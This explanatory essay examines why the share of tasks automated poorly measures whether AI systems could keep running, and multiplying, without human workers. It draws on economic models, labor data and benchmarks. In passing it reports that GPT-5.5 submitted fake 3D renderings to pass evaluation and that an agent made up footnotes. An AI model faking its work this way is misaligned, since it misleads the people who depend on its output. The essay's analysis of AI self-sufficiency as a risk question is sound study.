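# Why the share of tasks automated is a poor measure of AI's independence from human labor

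## When AI would no longer need human workers

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Economists often measure it by dividing a job, an industry or a whole economy into tasks and calculating the fraction that machines perform. This fraction is called the automation share, written β. It suggests that if machines do 95% of the tasks, AI is 95% of the way to doing without people. Economists care whether this is right because it bears on growth and wages. People who study the risks of AI care because an AI system that still needs human workers cannot outlast them.

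There is already some reason to doubt that high scores on job tasks mean AI can do without human workers. Epoch AI noted in *How close is AI to taking my job?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks, yet the economic effects of AI stayed muted. This alone doesn't prove much, because firms may have been slow to adopt the models, or the benchmark may leave out the parts of a job that are hard to test. But the tasks AI still can't do may also hold back everything else, in which case a higher score would not help.

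An activity depends on human labor to the extent that its output would fall if people stopped working in it. Dependence is complete if output would fall to zero, and it ends once output would continue indefinitely with nobody working. An automation share instead measures how work is divided between people and machines while people are still working. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra edits, uses farming as an example. Tractors and harvesters do a huge amount of the work, and giving them up would probably cut yields by well over 90%. Yet if nobody could do any farm work, yields would fall by 100%, just as they would have in the year 1000.

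### Self-sufficient AI

The point at which AI would no longer need human workers needs a definition that people can't easily weaken. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposed one in January 2026. It considers a set of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The set is self-sufficient if the AI systems could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human suddenly died.

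Space engineers had a related idea decades earlier. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), a NASA conference paper, proposed a factory on the Moon with automated maintenance and repair that could build duplicates of itself, which could then build more. People would still have controlled that factory remotely, whereas Cotra's definition requires that there be no human operators.

Capability alone does not satisfy the definition. Cotra imagines AI that could run power plants through robots, in a world where people still build and maintain the plants because nobody has handed the job over. If those people died, the AI systems would have to build and deploy the missing robots before the grid failed, and they might not manage it. *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, similarly distinguishes feasible from realized automation. Even if computers could do every kind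 of work, it may be better to leave some of it to people and use scarce computing power elsewhere.

Cotra doubts that the gap between capability and deployment would last more than a couple of years inside the AI industry, which is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and whose leading firms can take over the work of suppliers that lag. The journalist Timothy B. Lee is more skeptical, and their forecasts for self-sufficient AI lie decades apart. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee cited Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years earlier but still had not spread everywhere. He blamed some mixture of reliability, repair work and thin margins. The comparison is limited because chips earn far more than delivered lunches.

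In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) simulated an economy in which robots and AI could already replace every US worker and a planner expanded the economy as fast as its factories allowed. Even with plants running around the clock, the number of robots passed 20 million only around the fourth year. A couple of years therefore seems too short for AI to stop needing human workers for physical work, unless it needs far fewer than 20 million robots.

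Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which AI systems would do most of the research and robots would be common, but people would still do odd tasks and nobody could say how replaceable they were. The decisive test would be to hand a job over to AI completely, but firms would have no reason to do that when AI could only just manage the job. Planned Obsolescence calls that point adequacy and places it before parity and supremacy.

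### The AI production stack and its boundary

The AI production stack is everything needed to make and run AI systems: mines, materials, chip factories and their equipment, power plants, data centers, transport and repair. It spans much of the world. GLOBAÏA's map of the supply chain marks 394 sites, including the quartz mines of Spruce Pine in North Carolina, the rare-earth mine at Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia, and the Dutch town of Veldhoven, the source of every machine that prints chips with extreme ultraviolet light.

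Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, found it hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy, since somebody also has to mine the ores and move the goods. One workable rule is to start from a running data center and trace its inputs backward, then the inputs to those inputs, and so on. An activity is part of the stack if the data center would eventually stop without it. Repairing a power line therefore counts, while cutting hair does not. Some jobs count only in part, such as plumbing, which is included when it fixes a data center's cooling system but not when it fixes a kitchen sink.

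When 95% of the tasks in an economy are automated, whether AI still needs human workers depends on which tasks make up the other 5%. If those are all haircuts, waiting at tables and acting in plays, the data centers can run without people. If they include power line repairs that no machine can do, the data centers will eventually lose power.

National accounts can be used to estimate how much of today's output an autonomous economy would need. Binder divides each industry's output among the goods that other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out equipment, new equipment and buildings, and household consumption, leaving exports aside. To find the fastest rate at which an automated economy could grow, Binder sets household consumption to zero, which removes services such as haircuts. By Binder's estimate, only about 13% of US GDP goes into physical capital, including housing, and the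 rest is consumer goods and services that an autonomous industrial sector could not use.

The boundary of production, however, moves as people leave. When a mining company buys lunch for its miners, the accounts record the lunch as an input to ore. Binder finds many such costs inside production, including office space, driver cabs and payroll systems, that exist only because people work there. A fully automated mine would need no lunches, but if one indispensable job still required a person, that person would have to eat, so the farm, the kitchen and the delivery van would stay inside the boundary.

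Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work also grows without limit or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and running logistics are likely bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts probably are not. This resembles the split between work AI depends on, such as line repair, and work it doesn't, such as haircuts. But Restrepo also counts feeding and sheltering people as a likely bottleneck, which makes sense for an economy that exists to serve people. For the narrower question of whether AI needs human workers, food counts only while AI still needs some of them.

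### Maintenance, replacement and growth

"Doing without people" could mean keeping existing machines running, replacing them as they wear out, or building more of them. These standards differ greatly in difficulty and are easy to confuse.

Maintenance takes fuel, spare parts and something that can install them. In Cotra's scenario, swarms of robots maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings around them. AI would not need a chip factory at first, which can make it look more independent than it is. If 10% of the surviving chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, about half the computing capacity would remain after six and a half years, but the system would eventually fail.

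Replacing hardware requires nearly the whole supply chain, because chips wear out, and so do the machines that make them and the machines that make those machines. ASML's lithography machine factory in Veldhoven hardly matters to a data center this month, but over a few decades the data center cannot do without the factory's machines or a substitute.

AI systems would have to do even more to grow in number without human workers. Cotra notes that they could at first multiply through software alone, by distilling themselves into smaller models so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those savings ran out, more copies would require more quartz, wafers, buildings and power plants, and eventually new science to get around shortages. Growth also requires a different mix of work. In Binder's calculation, when the US economy grows as fast as it can, machinery rises from about 1% of output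 to 17%, and construction from about 5% to nearly 20%.

People do a lot of that construction work today. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projects how many person-years of skilled-trade labor the US will need to build AI infrastructure, and recommends considering immigration to fill the labor gap in the short run. If every construction crew stopped work tomorrow, the finished data centers would keep running, but the unfinished ones would not be completed. AI therefore depends on these workers by the growth standard but, for now, not by the maintenance standard.

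Cotra's definition, with its endless copies, sets the growth standard. For the question of whether AI could outlast people, replacement would be enough.

### Tasks, complements and the elasticity of substitution

Whether a few missing workers can stop all production depends on how tasks combine. A task is a piece of work that goes into a product, whether a person or a machine does it. A production function is a formula that turns the amount of each task into an amount of output. In a restaurant kitchen with two tasks, cooking and washing up, the output is dinners. The two tasks are complements if extra washing up does little to make up for a shortage of cooking. More clean pans help a cook who would otherwise have to wait for one, but beyond a certain point they don't lead to more dinners.

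The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing kitchen would change the ratio of washing up to cooking when their relative price changes by 1%. With C for cooking and W for washing up, and equal weight on each, a standard production function is

Y = [½·C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·W^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

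With 100 units of each task, output is 100 dinners at any σ. A machine then raises dishwashing from 100 to 1,000 units.

| σ | Dinners with washing up at 1,000 | Dinners with unlimited washing up | Dinners with washing up at 1,000 and no cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 182 | 200 | 0 |
| 1 | 316 | no limit | 0 |
| 2 | 433 | no limit | 250 |

When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements. Even unlimited washing up can raise the number of dinners only so far, and without a cook there are none. When σ is exactly 1, more washing up can raise the number of dinners without limit, but the kitchen still needs a cook. In the bottom row, where σ is 2, the kitchen makes 250 dinners with no cook. This is absurd and a good sign that σ for these two tasks is not 2.

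*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the economy with this formula, using a range of tasks and σ below 1. In the model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, so a dishwasher can replace a person at the sink. Different tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so even infinite output on any share of the tasks short of 100% leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links because the scarcest one limits total output. In research, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), computers invert matrices at great speed while people still decide which matrix to invert.

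If the kitchen has 20 equally weighted tasks, σ stays at 0.5, and machines can do 19 of the tasks without limit, the automation share is 95%. Output can rise as much as twentyfold, but it drops to zero if the one remaining worker leaves and no machine can do the last task at all. If a machine could do that task badly, and the worker was there only because people were cheaper or better, output would fall to a low level instead. The automation share is the same in both cases.

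Lee expects industry to move toward something like this arrangement. In a debate with Cotra, Lee described firms automating 95% to 99% of a person's job, hiring someone for the last 1%, and then scaling up the whole system. If each unit of output takes a hundredth of the human work it did before and output grows a hundredfold, firms need as many workers as before.

### Five measures

Five measures could serve to track how far AI still depends on human labor:

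- The automation share is the fraction of a defined list of tasks that machines perform.
- The labor cost share is what workers receive as a fraction of the value added in a sector or economy.
- Embodied labor is all the human work behind a product, including the work in its inputs, in their inputs, and so on back.
- Removal loss is the fraction of a sector's output that would disappear if people stopped working there, after a stated time for adjustment.
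- The minimum workforce is the smallest number of people, with given skills and in given places, who could keep the AI production stack running.

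## What an automation share counts

An automation share is a fraction, so it depends on what is counted in the numerator and denominator. *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reports that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Those tasks take up 34% of all working hours. Counting only the tasks where robots can compete with people on cost lowers the figure to 0.3% of job tasks. None of these figures measures the share of work that robots actually do.

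### Four meanings of "automated"

A task can count as automated if AI could speed it up, if AI can do it in a test, if people use AI for it, or if AI completes it with no person involved.

Economists call the potential for a speedup exposure. Exposure scores for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, go back to *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked whether such a model could make a task at least twice as fast. As Anthropic explains in a study of AI's impact on the labor market, a task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. (Confusingly, Eloundou and colleagues also call their score β. It is not the automation share.)

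The scores are high for office work. Computer and mathematical jobs average 94%, and Euronews (2026) lists 91.3% for management and 89% for legal work, compared with 59.9% for healthcare practitioners. With robots included, Anthropic puts exposure at about 80% of US job tasks by working time. But a job that scores 100% could still need a person for every task, for up to half the time each takes now. The scores also reflect the language models of early 2023, so they probably understate what AI could speed up today.

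Use is a stricter standard. Anthropic tracks how people use Claude in a series of reports called the Economic Index, and combines this data with the exposure scores in a measure called observed exposure. The measure starts from O\*NET, a database of the tasks in around 800 US occupations. A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and if it appears often enough in work-related Claude use. It gets full weight when Claude does the task and half weight when Claude only helps. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time they take, and averages the occupations, weighted by how many people work in them.

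By this measure, AI covers 33% of computer and mathematical work, about a third of what the exposure scores suggest. Coverage is 75% for computer programmers and zero for 30% of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards. Authorizing drug refills for pharmacies has an exposure score of 1, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for it. The measure leaves out work people do with other companies' models, so true use must be higher.

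For the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally above the observed exposure for their occupation and below the theoretical score. These users are not typical workers, since about 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees.

Whether people use AI for a task is also a poor measure of how much of the work they still do. When people write a blog post with Claude in a chat window, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work for long stretches on its own, the median session that produces a blog post has a single human prompt.

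The Index measures delegation with an automation share, the percentage of conversations in which the user either hands over a task outright or only gives feedback on the result. It was 43% in the Anthropic report that launched the Index. In September 2025, Anthropic reported about 50% for people using the Claude website and 77% for businesses that connect their own software to Claude. A conversation can count as automated even when a person stays involved, for example by telling Claude to make an email more casual. The share is also a percentage of conversations rather than of all work, so a firm that handed Claude one small task and did everything else by hand would score 100%.

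OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026. This figure comes closer to measuring independence from human labor, but it covers only the tasks that staff chose to hand over.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Tests of what AI can do differ mainly in how much of a job they include. GDPval, the OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-5.2 matched industry experts, consists of self-contained tasks. Epoch AI sees this as a general problem with benchmarks. Researchers want tests they can run quickly and often, so they favor clean tasks with a clear end, but real jobs include a lot of other work.

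Around the time GPT-5.2 reached parity, a writer at Epoch AI tried to hand some of that other work to AI. One task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the organization's website and newsletter, which is tedious and takes about two hours. The best attempt copied the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on whole freelance projects instead. They collected past work, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and kept 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work, which human evaluators compare with the professional's. The score is the percentage of projects on which they judge that the agent's work is at least as good and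 that a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an update to the index. In November its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3%, a result Anthropic released with *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Better models explain only part of the rise. In the July tests, a second AI agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times what the other models got. This seems fair, since a firm replacing a freelancer could do the same, but it means the score reflects the model, setup and budget together.

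The agent completes a project alone, but so far a human still has to check the result. AI evaluators that the index's developers tried in July overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about 2.5 times. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake renderings, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D model and looking at its geometry.

Both tests leave out work that would matter if people were gone. GDPval omits most of the work that connects one task to the next. The Remote Labor Index includes that work within a project but excludes physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Mazeika and colleagues also went back to the freelancers when a brief was unclear or files were missing. This makes the test fair, but on a real project the freelancer has to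 follow up on those problems.

Epoch AI found less independence on its own tasks than either test suggests. In the same month as the 41.3% score, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reported tests of six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

### Counting tasks, hours or wages

Even when everyone agrees on which tasks machines do, the share depends on how much each task counts. For example, software might have taken over two of the four tasks of a technician who looks after a data center's cooling system. The hours for each task are from a 40-hour week before the software arrived, and the hourly rate is what it would cost to hire somebody for that task alone.

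| Task | Hours a week | Hourly rate | Weekly cost | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sensor logs | 20 | $45 | $900 | Software |
| Planning maintenance | 12 | $45 | $540 | Software |
| Replacing failed parts | 6 | $20 | $120 | Technician |
| Cleaning filters | 2 | $20 | $40 | Technician |

If every task counts equally, the job is 50% automated, because software does two of the four tasks. By hours it is 80% automated (32 out of 40), and by wages 90% ($1,440 out of $1,600). Hours are a sensible measure of the technician's time that the software frees, and wages of the money it saves. None of the three is useful for judging whether the data center could do without the technician. If the technician doesn't replace parts, the cooling fails, whether that task counts as 25%, 15% or 7.5% of the job.

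Counting every task equally also makes the automation share depend on how finely someone divides the work. Suppose the work in the data center stays the same, but the person writing the list splits "reading sensor logs" into ten tasks, one each for temperature, humidity, water pressure and so on. The list now has 13 tasks, software does 11 of them, and the automation share rises from 50% to 85%. Splitting "replacing failed parts" into ten tasks instead, with separate entries for pumps, fans and valves, would lower the share from 50% to 15%.

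Weighting by hours or wages mostly solves this, because ten small tasks together weigh as much as the big one they came from. The share still depends somewhat on how finely the list divides the work. If software orders the new parts, which takes two of the six hours spent replacing failed parts, a coarse list still counts all six hours as human work. A finer list would count ordering as a separate, automated task, and the share by hours would rise from 80% to 85%.

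The Remote Labor Index reports both the percentage of projects completed and the dollars earned. The median project cost $200, but a few cost over $10,000, and together the projects were worth $143,991. An agent that completed only the cheaper half would score 50% by projects but earn at most about a sixth of the money.

Weights also need a date. The technician's hours have to come from before the software arrived, because the technician now spends the whole working week on things the software doesn't do. A new survey would find that the job was 0% automated. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans thinks the remaining work could expand to fill the day, or firms could need fewer people. If the work expands, a share with old weights would show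 90% automation while every worker was still there and fully occupied.

### Work that is missing from the list

Task lists omit some work, much of which other tasks depend on. They cover what a job normally involves, so they leave out most exceptions, such as a pump that fails in a way nobody has seen before. Repairing a machine is often part of a different occupation from the one whose tasks the machine took over. Handovers between jobs, such as telling the night shift what the day shift left half done, may appear on neither job's list.

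People may also need years in a job before they know what to write down. In Anthropic's survey, people with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Respondents most often named judgment and awareness of context as things AI would never be able to do. Experienced workers may know about parts of the job that newcomers haven't met, but they may also have harder jobs or overrate their own judgment.

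Other work appears only after a company starts using AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied a company that uses AI agents about as heavily as any. By August 2026, agents were working six interactive hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. So people started building tools to track the agents and spending time monitoring them. A task list made before the agents were introduced would omit this work, making the company look more automated than it is.

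Firms also redesign jobs after automating part of them. Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI starts to read medical images. Someone then has to monitor the AI, and the hospital can give that work to the radiologist or a new specialist. Researchers who track only the radiologist's old tasks would miss the specialist.

Longer lists would fix only some of this, because rare but essential work gets little weight even when it is listed. Suppose the cooling technician also spends 20 hours a year on emergencies that the list left out. In a working year of 2,000 hours, adding them lowers the automation share by hours only from 80% to 79.2%, even though the data center would overheat if nobody dealt with them.

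### The case for the measure

The automation share is still popular for good reasons, one of which is that people can observe it. A researcher can find out which tasks machines do in a chip factory by visiting it, but could only find out for certain how much the factory would produce without people if everyone left.

An automation share also allows comparisons over time, as long as the list of tasks stays the same. The Remote Labor Index uses a fixed set of projects, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% reflects a change in what agents can do, not in the projects. Jones and Tonetti estimate automation shares for US industries over several decades. The first edition of the Economic Index provides a baseline for later researchers. It found that about 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks and about 4% for at least three-quarters. Anthropic (2026) compared a week of Claude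 use in February 2026 with a sample from the previous November.

Comparing AI use over time requires more care than comparing test scores, because the users change too. Claude's early users were highly technical, and recent ones bring tasks from lower-paid work. A change in the Index could come from better AI, different users, or both.

The measure also shows where AI is being used. The gap between programmers at 75% and cooks at zero is informative even if neither number is quite right. According to Anthropic, official US forecasts of an occupation's job growth from 2024 to 2034 are 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, while scores based only on judgments about what AI could speed up show no such relationship. The link is weak, and the forecasters may have considered AI themselves, but it suggests that data on use add something to those judgments.

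Gans sees such measures as a way for researchers to decide where to look before they take up the harder questions of what remains and how it fits together. This seems right for the AI production stack too. A list of the chip factory tasks that only people do is an obvious place to start looking for weak links, even if its length is a poor guide to how much those tasks matter.

### The rate at which remaining tasks are automated

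How fast people's remaining tasks disappear is more informative than the automation share itself. If β̇ is the increase in the automation share per year, then the automation rate is

β̇ / (1 − β)

This is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If the share rises from 50% to 51% in a year, machines have taken over 2% of what was left. If it rises from 95% to 96%, they have taken over 20%. (The developers of the Remote Labor Index also use the term "automation rate", but for the share of projects that an agent completes.)

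The main advantage of the automation rate is that it doesn't depend on how many long-automated tasks are on the list. If machines do 50 of the 100 tasks on a list and take over another five within a year, the share rises from 50% to 55%, and the automation rate is 10%, because machines took over five of the 50 remaining tasks. If the list also included 400 tasks that machines took over generations ago, such as spinning thread and adding up columns of figures, the share would rise from 90% to 91%, which would make automation look almost complete and nearly stalled. The automation rate would still be 10%, because the added tasks don't change how many remained or how many machines took over that year.

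The automation rate also matters for output. In the 20-task kitchen, with σ at 0.5 and unlimited machine work on 19 of the tasks, output could rise at most twentyfold. If the amount of work on each remaining task stays the same, the ceiling in this example is 1/(1 − β) times the original output. Going from 50% to 51% automation lifts the ceiling from 2 to 2.04 times the original output, while going from 95% to 96% lifts it from 20 to 25 times. For small changes, the ceiling grows at the automation rate.

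Automation can cover a larger share of one kind of work than another yet be advancing more slowly there. By Anthropic's estimate, robots have gained the ability to do roughly 2% of the remaining physical work per year. They can now do three-quarters of physical tasks, so at that pace it would take about 34 years to halve the remaining quarter. On the Remote Labor Index, the share of projects that the best agents failed fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in little more than a year, a drop of about 40%. At that rate, agents would complete more than 75% of projects in less than two more years.

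Robots have automated a larger share of physical tasks than agents have of freelance projects, but the agents' share is growing much faster. The comparison is rough, because tasks and projects are different units and because the robot figure rests on 50 years of history and the agent figure on only one. Better AI could also make robots improve much faster. Still, physical work seems unlikely to run out first, even though the current shares alone would suggest it.

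The automation rate still depends on how finely someone divides the tasks that people do, and it treats all of those tasks as equally hard to automate. If machines took over 40% of the remaining tasks every year but could never splice a high-voltage cable, the rate would stay high until that was the only task left, and then drop to zero.

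## Why the remaining human tasks take a growing share of cost

If splicing high-voltage cable were the last task in the AI production stack that people still did, it might be well under 1% of the work but most of the cost, because machines would have made everything else cheap. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who was trying to explain why theaters, universities and city governments kept getting more expensive.

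### Baumol's two sectors

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides the economy into two sectors. Output per hour of work grows steadily in the progressive sector, which includes most manufacturing, and doesn't grow at all in the stagnant sector. Baumol's extreme example of stagnant work was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of human work however good the technology gets. Workers can change sectors, so wages in both rise together.

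If wages and output per hour in manufacturing both rise by 2% a year, the labor cost of an air conditioner stays the same. If horn players' wages also rise by 2% a year but they still need half an hour to play a piece, the labor cost of a performance rises by 2% a year and doubles in 35 years.

Whether the stagnant sector also takes a growing share of spending depends on how buyers respond to the higher price. Baumol worked through two cases. In the first, people spend a fixed share of their money on each sector, so they buy fewer performances as the price rises. The stagnant sector's share of cost stays constant while its output shrinks relative to the other sector's. Baumol thought this was happening to handmade pottery and stately homes.

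In the second case, people want the two outputs in fixed proportions whatever they cost. Suppose half the workforce starts in each sector, and the progressive sector then becomes nine times as productive. To keep the outputs in proportion, 90% of workers now have to be in the stagnant sector. Labor is the only cost in Baumol's model, so that sector also takes 90% of spending. Output of both goods has risen by 80%, but it can never double, because that would take the whole workforce in the stagnant sector and leave no one to make manufactured goods. Baumol saw higher education as close to this case, because families kept paying higher fees for degrees that good jobs required.

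Like education and unlike pottery, work that a data center can't run without stays in demand as it gets more expensive. The operator can't respond to expensive cable repairs by having far fewer of them. But Baumol's reason why some work stays slow is that the labor is itself what people are paying for, as in a concert or a classroom. That reason doesn't apply to the AI production stack, where it doesn't matter whether a person or a robot replaces a cooling pump. Human tasks in the stack stay slow only as long as machines can't do them, so their cost could stop rising quite suddenly.

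### From sectors to tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, replaces Baumol's two sectors with two groups of tasks, those done by machines and those done by people. Automation moves a task from people to machines. The tasks combine in the same way as cooking and washing up in the kitchen example, but there are a great many of them, all with equal weight.

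Let L be the amount of labor, K the number of machines, and A the amount of work one machine can do. Machines do a fraction β of the tasks. If people divide their time evenly among the tasks that remain, each of those gets L/(1−β) units of work. Each machine task gets AK/β. Output is then

Y = [β·(AK/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)·(L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The labor cost share also requires a wage. In a competitive market, firms hire until one more unit of labor adds only as much to output as it costs, so the wage is the derivative of Y with respect to L. Multiplying the wage by L gives total pay, and dividing by Y gives labor's share of cost, s:

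s = (∂Y/∂L)·L/Y = (1−β)^(1/σ)·(L/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

Machines receive the rest. Dividing labor's share by theirs gives

s/(1−s) = ((1−β)/β)^(1/σ)·(AK/L)^((1−σ)/σ)

The first factor in this equation shrinks as machines take over more tasks. If σ is below 1, the second grows as machines get better or more numerous. Aghion and colleagues describe this as a race. Automation adds to the tasks machines do, while cheaper machine work makes the tasks they already do worth less.

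With σ at 0.5 the formulas become much simpler:

Y = 1/[β²/(AK) + (1−β)²/L]

s = (1−β)²·Y/L

As machine work grows without limit, the term with AK approaches zero, so output can never exceed L/(1−β)². Labor's share equals output divided by this ceiling. When labor's share is high, output is already near the ceiling, and better machines can add little unless they take over more tasks.

### An economy with 90% of tasks automated

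Suppose there is one unit of labor and one unit of machines, with σ at 0.5. If people did every task, output would be 1. Machines can do 90% of the tasks but not the other 10%.

When machine productivity is 9, each machine task gets 9/0.9 = 10 units of work and each human task gets 1/0.1 = 10. The machine term in the formula is 0.81/9 = 0.09 and the labor term is 0.01. They add up to 0.10, so output is 10 and labor's share is 0.01/0.10, or 10%. The first three rows of the table show what happens as the machines improve.

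| Tasks automated | Machine productivity | Output | Highest possible output | Labor cost share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 1 |
| 90% | 81 | 50 | 100 | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 810 | 91 | 100 | 91% | 83 |
| 99% | 810 | 763 | 10,000 | 8% | 58 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 2,500 |

Making the machines nine times as productive raises output fivefold, but another tenfold improvement less than doubles it. By then each machine task gets 900 units of work, while each human task still gets 10. People are doing the same tasks at the same speed as in the first row, but their share of income has risen from 10% to 91%.

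The ceiling of 100 assumes that everyone whose old tasks were automated has moved to the remaining ones, so that each of those gets ten times as much labor as before. If nobody could move, perhaps because it takes years to train a cable splicer, each remaining task would get only its original amount of labor, and output could never exceed 10, the lower ceiling of 1/(1−β) that applied in the kitchen. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, treats σ and the speed at which workers switch tasks as the two main determinants of how tight such bottlenecks are. By default, the model assumes workers switch instantly, which probably makes the bottlenecks look looser than they would be in practice.

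### Better machines against more automated tasks

In the fourth row, the machines are as productive as in the third, but they can now do 99% of the tasks. Each automated task gets slightly less machine work, 818 units instead of 900. People now do a tenth as many tasks, so each of those gets 100 units of human work instead of 10. Because human work is much less scarce relative to machine work, labor's share falls from 91% to 8%, even as output rises more than eightfold.

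The wage also falls overall, from 83 to 58, but it first climbs to about 217 as automation rises from 90% to around 96.5%. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) has a similar turning point. With σ at 0.2 and ten times as much capital as labor, wages rise ever faster until machines do about 80% of the tasks, then fall by about 85%. Somebody who watched only wages in such an economy would have little warning of the fall.

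In the last row, the machines improve again. At a productivity of 9,801, labor's share is back at 50%, the same as in the second row, although output is a hundred times as high and people do a tenth as many tasks.

In every row, output would be zero without people, although some output would remain if machines could do the last tasks, even badly. Production therefore depends completely on people whether the labor share is 8% or 91%, and the share can change without changing that dependence.

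Total pay can also keep growing as people's tasks disappear, as it does between the second row and the last. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a more general condition. As the automation share approaches 100%, labor income collapses only if the loss of human tasks outweighs workers' gains from technology that makes them more productive and from changes elsewhere in the economy, such as more capital to work with.

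The two forces are connected, because expensive human work gives firms a reason to automate it. In the first row, where machine productivity is 9, extending the machines from 90% to 99% of tasks would lower output from 10 to about 9.2. Firms wouldn't bother, because they would be taking machines away from work they already do to replace people who are just as cheap. In the third row, the same step would raise output from 91 to 763. Labor's high share of cost then gives firms a strong incentive to automate the remaining tasks, though they may not be able to.

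Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The share of tasks automated approaches 100%, but the machines' share of income levels off at around a third. Workers still earn about two-thirds of income while doing almost none of the tasks. Sectors that were automated early, such as farming, shrink as a part of GDP, and only newly automated tasks keep the machines' total share from falling.

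This result needs fairly special conditions. If automation is fast enough relative to investment, the machines' share goes to 100% instead. The steady outcome also requires that machines get no better at tasks they already do, which Aghion and colleagues admit is too extreme, citing the progression from plow to tractor to combine harvester to GPS. In another of their simulations, machines improve slowly throughout, and 30-year bursts of automation alternate with 30-year pauses. The machines' share tends to rise during the bursts and fall during the pauses. Theory alone can't determine which force is stronger, but data on US industries since 1950 give some idea of which has been.

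### When σ is 1 or more

So far σ has been below 1. The next table keeps 90% of tasks automated, with one unit each of labor and machines, and varies σ.

| σ | Labor share at productivity 9 | Labor share at 81 | Labor share at 810 | Output at 810 | Output at 810 without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 50% | 91% | 91 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 574 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 746 | 729 |

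When σ is exactly 1, the Baumol effect disappears. As machine work gets cheaper, firms use just enough more of it to keep labor's share at 1−β. As in the kitchen example, output can grow without limit but is still zero without people. This is Baumol's pottery case, in which each sector's share of spending stays fixed.

At σ = 2, labor's share falls as machines improve, even if they take over no more tasks. When machine productivity is 810, removing all human workers would reduce output by only about 2%. This is the only row in which a small labor share means that the economy could do without people.

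In 1998, the economist Joseph Zeira published an early model of automation that sets σ at 1. As Aghion and colleagues point out, it predicts that growth and capital's share of income both rise as automation proceeds. In the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, despite a great deal of automation. That stability is weak evidence about σ, because it could result from a σ below 1 or, as Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo proposed, from people inventing new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones.

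Economists can estimate σ only from past changes, which are much smaller than those in the tables. A restaurant that buys a faster dishwasher may need slightly less of the cook's time, because the cook no longer has to rinse pans. An estimate based on that small change could make cooking and washing up look like good substitutes, even though no number of dishwashers can replace the cook. The formula assumes that σ is the same at every mix of tasks, which matters most at the extremes, where nobody has any data.

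### Automation that feeds on data

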